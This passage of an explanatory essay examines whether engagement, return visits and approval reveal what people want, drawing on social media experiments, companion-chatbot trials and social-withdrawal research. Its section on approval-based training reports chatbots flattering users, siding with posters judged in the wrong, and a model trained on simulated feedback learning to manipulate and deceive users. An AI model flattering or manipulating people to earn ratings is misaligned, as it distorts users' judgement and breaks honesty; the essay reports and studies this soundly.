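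The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rival is plausible. Few people buy gym memberships for the pleasure of buying them, and an analyst who rules this out can do better, but doing so requires another assumption that can't be inferred from behaviour. The rival is more plausible for phone use. Someone who gains 1 from scrolling and loses 1.6 the next day behaves at eleven o'clock exactly like someone who gains 0.2 and loses nothing, because this kind of discounting halves the next day's loss. With γ = 0.9, the first should go to sleep and the second should carry on.

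### How a feed can hold people longer and help them less

Platforms make the inference harder because they select posts using the same behaviour the analyst is trying to interpret. They treat engagement as a sign of what users want, then show them more of what they engage with. Critics usually blame the profit motive for the results. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan instead imagine a platform that cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only how long they stay.

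Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. The reflective self gains v on average from each post it still wants to see, and gives up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each post, it wants another with probability q. The impulsive self merely reacts, and with probability p a post appeals to it so much that the person moves on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene. They call p "moreishness", a word used for snacks such as potato chips.

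A visit then has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains v − W per post. Because its interest ends with probability 1 − q after each post, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. In the second, the reflective self would like to leave but must wait for a post that doesn't hook the impulsive self. That takes p/(1 − p) further posts on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

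expected posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app at all.

More moreishness raises the first quantity and lowers the second. Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1.

| What the platform serves | q | p | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
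| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish posts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| The most moreish feed the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| A still more moreish feed | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform measures only the length of visits, an increase from five posts to ten looks the same whether the platform has doubled the user's benefit or eliminated it. If it keeps making changes that reduce the benefit, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the feed that maximises time spent leaves the user with a net benefit of exactly zero. This also holds if posts that are more moreish are somewhat more valuable, although a moderate amount of moreishness then benefits the user.

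The time people spend on a platform and the benefit they get from it can also diverge without any impulsiveness. Someone who wants to know how to pair their earphones is best served by one clear video, but will spend longer on the platform if it offers five poor ones. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the feed that maximises time is not the best one for the user, it is either more moreish than the best one, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per post.

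If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising the time users spend comes close to maximising their benefit. A host who keeps refilling the salad bowl because guests keep emptying it is probably right to do so. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out which kind of content it has by asking users whether longer visits leave them more satisfied, or by checking whether they tend to leave as soon as the feed inserts a break.

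These conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, so the model can't establish whether they should count as such. The second is that the reflective self knows how moreish the feed is. On average, therefore, a bad feed leaves users worse off than a better feed would, but never worse off than having no feed. Someone who misjudged their own impulses could end up worse off than with no feed. If they expected p = 0.8 but the feed had p = 0.9, they would open the app expecting to gain 1 and would lose 4.

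### Paying people to scroll less

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published in June, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2026) divide addiction into habit formation, where use today increases use later, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. To measure both, they recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that logged their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomised treatment targeted habit formation and the other targeted self-control problems.

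To test for habit, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. People whose use reflected only a stable taste for these apps should have returned to their old level of use straight away. Habit is not necessarily a mistake, though. Allcott and colleagues point out that it can reflect learning or investment, as it presumably does for someone who gets more out of a platform after finding the right people to follow.

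"Digital Addiction" (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested for self-control problems by letting some participants set a daily time limit on each app, which took effect the next day. When participants reached a limit, the app closed. They were randomly assigned to be able to extend their time immediately, after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 89 per cent of the group used the feature, and the group's app use over twelve weeks was 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, lower than the control group's. In the final weeks, 78 per cent still had limits low enough to restrict their use. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People would have little reason to pay for a feature that only removes options unless they worried about using the apps more than they intended.

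The high uptake was partly due to the procedure. The surveys asked participants how much they would ideally use each app, and then encouraged them to set limits to match. Beforehand, only about a quarter had expressed interest in limits, and 5 per cent of the people who took the first survey were already using an app to restrict their phone use. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this encouragement would have had a smaller effect. But participants are unlikely to have put up with apps closing on them for twelve weeks just to please the researchers.

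The experiment also shows that inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour can be misleading. Participants correctly predicted that being paid to cut down would reduce their use even after the payments ended. Someone who knows this, and knows that payments start in three weeks, should begin cutting down early to make the later reduction easier. Participants' early reduction was only about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of habit. An analyst with only the usage data would have wrongly concluded that they didn't know their use was habit-forming.

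Participants were also slightly naive about temptation. The control group repeatedly underestimated its future use, by about 6 minutes a day or 4 per cent, even though the researchers had just told each person how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks. Kleinberg and colleagues' protected user, who foresees every lapse, is therefore an idealisation, though perhaps not far from reality.

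### Where the 31 per cent comes from

Allcott and colleagues' best-known estimate is that self-control problems, amplified by habit, cause 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 of the 153 minutes a day that participants spent on these apps. They calculated this using an economic model. The reduction they observed from the limits was about 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks.

In the model, a person planning ahead values x hours of use at u(x), but when the time comes acts as if the value were u(x) + θx, where θ is the strength of temptation. The payments of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, which shows how use responds to a price. If the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, the 24 minutes they cut imply a temptation of about $1.09 an hour.

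Habit then doubles the effect. From the rate at which the effect of the payments faded, the researchers estimated how strongly past use feeds present use. Their figures imply that a lasting cut of one minute a day eventually weakens the habit enough to remove about another 0.49 minutes, which weakens it further. The total long-run reduction D therefore satisfies

D = 24 + 0.49 D,

which gives D ≈ 48 minutes.

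The model predicted that limits would weaken the habit and so have a larger effect over the weeks, but the effect shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices, or that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. The data directly support a reduction of around 16 per cent, but the other half of the estimate depends on an amplification that the limit group did not show.

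The 31 per cent figure may also be too low. Limits that people can extend or evade probably don't remove all temptation, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger figures, as did reweighting the sample to resemble the American population. But a limit can cut off a conversation that someone would have endorsed having, and the calculation counts those lost minutes as temptation.

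In every version, the standard for judging use is what the person would have chosen beforehand. The researchers make this assumption openly, and it lets them quantify overuse, but their data could not have contradicted it. Someone who thinks people plan their evenings too strictly could accept every measurement in the study and describe the 48 minutes as an escape from an overambitious plan.

There are also large differences behind the average. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, and for more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. These figures are also model estimates, with temptation inferred from how tight people made their limits. Time spent is a fairly good guide to what someone in the first group would have planned, but for someone in the second it could be off by an hour and a half or more a day.

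Reducing the lost minutes had little effect on wellbeing, which suggests they weren't doing serious harm. Payment raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and the limits raised it by 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. People did seem to gain more control over their phone use, as they reported fewer lapses such as using the phone for longer than they intended or losing sleep over it.

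Six weeks at most is a short time to become happier, and the study predates the spread of short-video feeds. It also excluded minors and took place early in the pandemic, although the effect of the limits stayed fairly stable as the pandemic developed. The researchers didn't record what people were looking at, so the experiment can't show whether doomscrolling is more compulsive than ordinary use. If it is, the average for all use understates its share of lapses.

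### What people click on and what they ask for

Total time can't show which posts a person wanted to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with users' stated preferences post by post in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets or a pause of at least two minutes. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

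Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend longer on the site with the algorithm than with a simple list of recent tweets, so their behaviour suggests that they prefer the algorithm. But when users were asked to rate the tweets, they rated the algorithm's only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones overall, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier than the recent ones (by 0.75 standard deviations), and they left readers angrier.

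On most topics, engagement pointed in roughly the right direction but was a weak guide. On politics, which is presumably where much doomscrolling happens, it pointed the wrong way. The users were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated about twenty tweets in a row, which people don't normally do when reading a feed.

Part of the explanation may be that platforms lump together actions with different meanings. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a study, led by Ziv Epstein and Michael Bernstein, of 715 users of X (formerly Twitter). The researchers asked users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Posts from accounts that users chose to follow reflected the users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those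 values than posts that matched them.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the clash came mainly from replies. People tended to like and repost what they agreed with, but often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, yet they seem to have had an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that predicting replies had been the largest source of such posts. He said the company had since given far more weight to replies to friends, which reduced the problem by an order of magnitude.

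This is a simpler failure than present bias. A person who writes an angry reply may not want to see another such post, either now or on reflection, and the algorithm wrongly treats the reply as a request for more. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, its behavioural model is wrong for one action. If Bier is right, a platform can fix much of this without deciding whether to follow a person's immediate or reflective preferences. But the study was observational, and some people do enjoy arguing.

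A more direct test is to change the feed and see how people respond. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month experiment in which researchers gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Participants saw less toxic content but enjoyed the platform as much as before. If their engagement with toxic posts had reflected a strong taste for them, they should have enjoyed the platform less when they saw fewer of them.

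### Wants or ideals?

Defenders of the feeds can still point out that many people say they are content with their phone use. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 42 per cent of participants wanted no change in their use, while 40 per cent wanted to cut it by over a fifth. Only 19 per cent thought their phone made their life worse. An assistant that treated every late night of scrolling as a lapse would overrule many people who had expressed no regret.

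Even for people who overuse social media, the loss may be small compared with the benefit. The first minute beyond what someone planned is almost as good as the last minute they wanted. In the model, the loss grows steadily from zero to a rate of $1.09 an hour over the 24 minutes, or about 22 cents a day. Allcott and colleagues put the total loss for all American users at roughly $20 billion a year. They cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first leaves out any cumulative effects of habit, and the usual ways of valuing a platform can count the fear of being left out as a benefit. Still, it seems mostly right to infer from hours of use that a person values social media,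 but wrong to extend that inference to the last half hour of the evening.

The defender also argues that surveys may record what people think they ought to want. This objection is easy to see in the methods of *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), a study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants spent a minute scrolling through a mock feed of eight news posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in their ideal feed. They reacted to unreliable sources about as often as to reliable ones, but gave significantly more coins to the reliable ones.

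Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if they reacted to low-quality news in the mock feed and then gave that category no more than one coin. This criterion was easy to meet, since an equal split would give each post only 1.25 coins, and only four of the people who got that far did not meet it. The researchers excluded those four because they wanted to interview people with a gap, and based their analysis on the remaining 20 who completed the interviews. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are. The coins also measured participants' *ideal* feed, so someone could honestly give them to fact-checkers and still want gossip late at night.

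In the interviews, participants built a feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds put trustworthy sources at the top and differed from an engagement ranking even more than a random ordering did. They were also about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues instead re-sorted real users' feeds by what each user had asked to see. The new feeds contained less anger and hostility, mainly because they dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level.

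The samples and materials differ too much for a firm comparison, but the contrast fits the defender's suspicion. People show more of their own tastes when they rate their own tweets than when they design a feed for somebody else, where they describe what a good feed should contain. The contrast also suggests that not all stated preferences are ideals, since someone trying to look open-minded would not ask to hear less from their opponents. Surveys seem to reveal more about what people want when the questions are closer to actual choices. In Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), people set the weights on different values themselves and software re-ranked their feeds accordingly. The resulting feeds still differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

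The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment came even closer, because participants had to live with them. People who merely thought they ought to use their phones less could have said so in the survey and left the limits off. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which is a real sacrifice but only 20 cents a day. The average also covers people who differ enormously. The woman with parents in the besieged city, for example, might well have refused the limits however much she was offered.

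## Does coming back to a chatbot show that it helps?

Someone who talks to a chatbot every night at eleven leaves much the same record as the late-night scroller. An analyst who assumes people choose well will conclude that this person values the conversation more than sleep, a book or a call to a friend. That conclusion is more tempting than it is with a news feed, because people often bring a chatbot a problem, and a second visit suggests the first one helped.

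Coming back to a chatbot doesn't necessarily show that it helps. People also return for pleasure, out of habit, because they have grown attached to it, or because they can't afford a therapist and have no friend to call. We would expect ratings, wellbeing and later use to differ depending on the reason.

| Why the person returns | How they rate the conversations | Their wellbeing | Their use over time |
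|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Helpful throughout | Improves where the problem was | Follows the need, and stops when the problem is solved |
| Pleasure | Enjoyable, but less so as the novelty fades | A brief lift in mood | Falls as the enjoyment falls |
| Habit | Increasingly indifferent | Little change | Outlasts the enjoyment, but weakens after a break |
| Attachment | They feel close to the chatbot and sad when a conversation ends | Could go either way | Continues even if the conversations get worse |
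| No affordable alternative | Better than nothing | Low to begin with | Falls once a friend or therapist is available |

These are rough expectations, and one person may return for several of these reasons at once. For the first few weeks, all five reasons could produce the same log of visits.

Psychologists distinguish wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but people with an addiction can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. A reward function inferred from visits to a chatbot measures only wanting. It is the same whether the person still enjoys the conversations or stopped enjoying them weeks ago, so a researcher has to measure liking separately.

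### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both in two trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how far a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest. Participants could have overridden a written instruction to be friendly or formal, so the team changed the model's internal activity instead. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model's replies warmer when added to its activations at one layer and colder when subtracted. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose, and the trials used five values from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. In a preliminary study of 297 people, perceived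 warmth rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned them to a value of λ and to either emotional topics or British politics. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered a survey a month later.

After the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people growing to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two throughout the month.

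Participants' wanting, by contrast, increased. Every Friday, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. People with a warm version scored 6 points higher on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions and slightly faster with the warmer ones, mostly in the final week, when daily access was about to end. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

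Growing attachment isn't a bad sign in itself. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships while attachment deepens. But participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by nearly 2 points a week, and it fell faster with the warmer versions.

Warmth did not detectably improve users' wellbeing. On a combined measure of anxiety, depression and general wellbeing, the difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough that a true difference above 0.05 is unlikely. The difference in loneliness and social connection was 0.04, also statistically indistinguishable from zero. People felt a little better immediately after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the month.

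The team assigned warmth at random, so these differences can't have arisen from lonelier people choosing friendlier chatbots. The extra warmth made people want the chatbot more without making it more useful or improving their wellbeing, and much of the extra enjoyment wore off. This is good evidence that wanting and liking can diverge, but weaker evidence of addiction, since participants still found the warm versions slightly more engaging at the end.

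Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Liking fell for 41 per cent and wanting rose for 68 per cent, so about 28 per cent would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. In the more informative randomised comparison, roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also emotional, it was one more for every 11.

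Although 79 per cent of participants attended every session, this is weak evidence of wanting because the researchers paid them £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completing each week. The evidence of wanting therefore comes mainly from what people said about their feelings and intentions. Some of the sadness in the last week may have been about losing a pleasant source of income, although this should have affected the warm and cold groups equally. In the one behavioural test, people could choose to spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. After a month, 44 per cent did so, but on average the warm versions didn't prompt significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

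Payment also kept people in the trial who would otherwise have left. Outside a trial, people who get bored after three days stop visiting, leaving those who suit the chatbot or have become attached to it. A paid trial can show what a month of use does to an ordinary person, but not who would choose to use a chatbot for a month, or why. The wellbeing result also compares chatbots with each other. To judge whether daily conversation helps at all, Kirk and colleagues had to compare the two trials, and they had not randomly assigned people between them.

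### What people do when the payments stop

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, checked what people chose afterwards. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished earned $110, plus bonuses of up to $10 a week for taking part every day.

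Both groups did their task on 6.6 days a week, so an analyst who saw only this log would infer that people valued Replika and the word games equally. Four weeks after the study ended, 62 per cent of the word-game group said they had kept playing after the payments stopped, but only 22 per cent of the chatbot group said they had kept chatting. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 26 were still playing by then and six were still chatting.

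Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would also fit if the participants enjoyed Wordle more. The participants also tried Replika because a study asked them to, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may be much more likely to keep using it.

The trial found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. With fewer than 80 people in each, it could easily have missed a modest effect. The chatbot group did report a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

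People's own reports of benefit also seem unreliable. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day), yet they did no better on the social-health questionnaire. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, examined 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 of the trial's Replika users and found that how much they liked the interactions did not correlate with their wellbeing. Users who talked more about emotional distress, or belittled themselves more, tended to like the chatbot more. The signs of distress that went with declining self-esteem and social health were largely different ones. With 52 people, though, a true correlation of 0.2 would usually fail to reach significance, and with 44 kinds of remark tested against several outcomes, some links would appear by chance.

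Returning to a chatbot for pleasure is reasonable even if it brings no measurable benefit. Many people do a daily crossword for the same reason, and few expect it to improve their social health. But visits made for pleasure aren't evidence that a chatbot is relieving loneliness or replacing a therapist.

### Heavy users and lonely users

Averages over the general public may hide what happens to the heaviest chatbot users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, but a small group of heavy users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. In the survey, heavy users of the voice mode were only slightly more likely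 than others to call ChatGPT a friend.

The same collaboration ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that people who spent more time on it ended up slightly lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, after allowing for how they had started. The researchers randomly assigned the topic and whether the chatbot used text or one of two voices, but participants decided how long to talk. People having a bad month may have talked for longer, so the result doesn't show that longer use caused the harm. A later version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

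Year-long studies suggest that loneliness and chatbot use may each influence the other. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, the only significant link was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

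Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it. People who had already made the chatbot a large part of everyday life were the most likely to have continued. Using it mainly for companionship, or confiding in it, made no clear difference. Continued use therefore looks more like habit than attachment, although frequent use may also mean that someone finds the service useful.

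Users who stayed heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, and Zhang and colleagues traced most of the link to less time spent with other people in person. But they measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so the data can't establish which came first. A person who turned to a chatbot because their friends had moved away would show the same combination.

For that person, the relevant comparison is between an evening with the chatbot and an evening alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower wellbeing. Their wellbeing might be even lower without the companion. Returning to a product that isn't good can be sensible if the alternative is poor, as it was for the students who kept TikTok because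 everyone else had it.

There is direct evidence that a conversation with an AI companion can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026) found that it helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred over a week of daily use, and people underestimated how much the conversations helped. Someone who underestimates the benefit will visit less often than would be good for them, the opposite of the scroller's problem.

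These findings are compatible with the month-long trials, which found no lasting gain. A chatbot can bring relief every evening without fixing the underlying problem, as a painkiller can without healing an injury, and the person who returns to it is not necessarily making a mistake. Whether the relief is worth having depends largely on what the person would otherwise have done. They lose little if the chatbot replaces an hour of lying awake, but they could lose a lot if it replaces a phone call that might have led to a friendship, and that evening's rating would not reflect the loss.

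### When approval becomes the reward

Developers act on this kind of inference when they use people's approval to train the next version of a chatbot. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message, and a preference model learns to predict which they will choose. The model gives each reply a score, usually on the assumption that people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If 60 per cent of people choose a flattering reply over a candid one, the flattering reply scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Training then rewards the chatbot for high-scoring replies. Enough of this training would turn a modest majority preference into flattery every time, much as the bedtime assistant turned ninety nights of scrolling into a hundred.

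Approval also depends on when it is measured. Kirk and colleagues found that the advantage of warmth was nearly three times as large in the first session of their trial as in the twentieth. They note that developers typically collect preferences from single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. Collecting them later would have weakened the case for a warm chatbot but not reversed it.

Warmth also tends to bring sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. On Kirk and colleagues' sycophancy tests, the model's average score rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how people respond to sycophancy. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.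 Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models told the poster they were not in 51 per cent of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who used the sycophantic one were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by half a point. They also rated its replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Some of them may have been right, and the experiment measured what they intended to do, not whether they apologised. But in a second experiment, 804 people judged quarrels in which readers had agreed that the person was at fault, and the effects on their judgement were larger. People approved more of advice that was worse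 by those readers' standard, and were more willing to return for it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used automated classifiers to flag conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those flagged as moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

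The study also describes users who let Claude write messages to partners or relatives, sent them, and regretted it. One wrote that "it wasn't me". These users gave fewer thumbs-up than average, so this finding and the previous one don't together show that people approve of conversations they later regret. But the classifiers could identify such cases only if the user came back to the same conversation and described what had happened, often with regret, so the bad outcome could still affect the rating. If someone regretted the message the next day and never mentioned it, the data wouldn't show the regret, though they might include an earlier thumbs-up. Nobody knows how common this is.

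Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, and most of the users who had acted on such a belief still held it. This is more troubling for any method that relies on approval, because these users could not see that something had gone wrong and so could not reject the lapse on reflection.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, it did not reliably discourage such replies and sometimes preferred them. An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), reports an experiment that repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Because the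 users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often real users reward manipulation or deception. Developers also train models on material derived from written principles, which can discourage such behaviour.

### Inferring what the chatbot favours

The same methods can also be applied to a chatbot's replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the chatbot as the demonstrator and examines which responses it favours when a user is vulnerable. The state is the category of the user's latest message. There are five, and they include inner distress, a request for help and a strongly held belief. The action is the category of the chatbot's reply. There are seven, and they include advice, a follow-up question, agreement, and a group that combines pushback, boundary-setting and referral elsewhere. A language model labelled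 about 47,000 turns from GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning then gave a reward for each type of reply in each state, and from those rewards a policy.

When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to offer advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika, which mostly asked questions. Differences between the users may explain part of this gap, because the GPT-4.1 transcripts came from a study with 110 participants, whereas users of the other two services chose which conversations to donate.

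Participants assigned to GPT-4.1 talked to the model weekly for four weeks, with memory carried over between sessions, and its policy changed. When users expressed inner distress, the probability that it asked a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week. The combined category of pushback, boundaries and referrals rose by about 4 points a week, but only 8 per cent of the replies behind that rise were real pushback. Users' messages fell into much the same mix of categories throughout, although users may have disclosed more or less within each one.

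An analyst who treats four weeks of return visits as one repeated choice assumes that the chatbot stays the same. If it asks fewer questions each week, a user who feels less understood may be noticing a real change, and their falling enjoyment may not be due to boredom.

Chu and colleagues call the reward they recovered an "effective reward", meaning the one that best explains how the whole system behaves, and say that it does not reveal what the developer trained the chatbot to do. A smoothed count of how often each reply followed each kind of message predicted new conversations almost as well overall as the inferred policy, though the policy did better in situations with little data. The model also leaves out what the chatbot said in its previous turn, even though that helps predict the next one.

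The study calls a chatbot's habits its "policy" without suggesting that they are good. Chu and colleagues conclude that none of the three chatbots reliably meets the standard set by research on how to support people in distress. They could judge this only because their standard did not come from the demonstrator's behaviour.

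## What does withdrawal reveal?

"Withdrawal" can mean keeping away from other people, leaving a service, or distress at losing something one has come to rely on. An algorithm that learns from choices will usually treat a night at home or a deleted app as a lack of interest, and distress at a loss as a sign of strong interest, but either conclusion can be badly wrong.

### Staying away from people

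To understand why somebody spends most evenings alone, psychologists ask how much that person wants company and how much they want to avoid it. *Perks of the Pandemic?* describes the categories that follow from a model Jens Asendorpf proposed in 1990. Shy people want company but are afraid of it. Unsociable people don't fear company but prefer solitude. Avoidant people don't much want company and actively keep away from it.

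A record of how often someone stays home in the evening can't distinguish these motives. Suppose company is worth 10 to a shy person but anxiety subtracts 12, while for an unsociable person it is worth 1 and the effort subtracts 3. Going out leaves both 2 worse off than staying home, so with β = 1 both stay home on 88 per cent of evenings. If a quiet dinner with one friend halves the shy person's anxiety and the unsociable person's effort, the shy person will accept 98 per cent of the time and the unsociable person 38 per cent.

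Researchers distinguish the motives for withdrawal by asking people about them. In *Motivations for Social Withdrawal, Mental Health, and Well-Being in Emerging Adulthood*, Sette, Pecora and colleagues (2023) had 348 Italian university students rate how well statements described them. A statement about shyness read "Feeling nervous to interact with others despite the desire to do so". Other statements were about choosing solitude out of dislike for people, or preferring to go out. The team then used a statistical method that looks for clusters of similar answers and found four groups.

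| Group | Share of students | Loneliness | Satisfaction with life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not withdrawn | 65% | Low | High |
| Unsociable | 12% | Lower than in the shy and avoidant groups | Similar to the non-withdrawn group |
| Shy | 17% | High | Low |
| Avoidant | 7% | High | Low |

The team used the students' moods as well as their motives to form the groups, so some of the differences in wellbeing could come from how the groups were formed. But the three withdrawn groups reported similar moods, so mood doesn't explain why the unsociable students were less lonely than the shy ones. Still, all three withdrawn groups, including the unsociable students, reported more symptoms of depression than the other students. Nine in ten participants were women, and the study measured motives rather than hours spent alone. *Social withdrawal subtypes and psychological well-being in Chinese emerging and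 early adults* describes unsociability more favourably, as a protective factor.

An assistant that never suggests company to people who stay home would therefore suit many unsociable people but fail shy people. It is harder to say what it should do for avoidant people. Sette and colleagues mention a theory that repeated rejection gradually removes the wish for company, which would make avoidance an adaptive preference, like the fox's dislike of the grapes he can't reach.

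### Giving up on company

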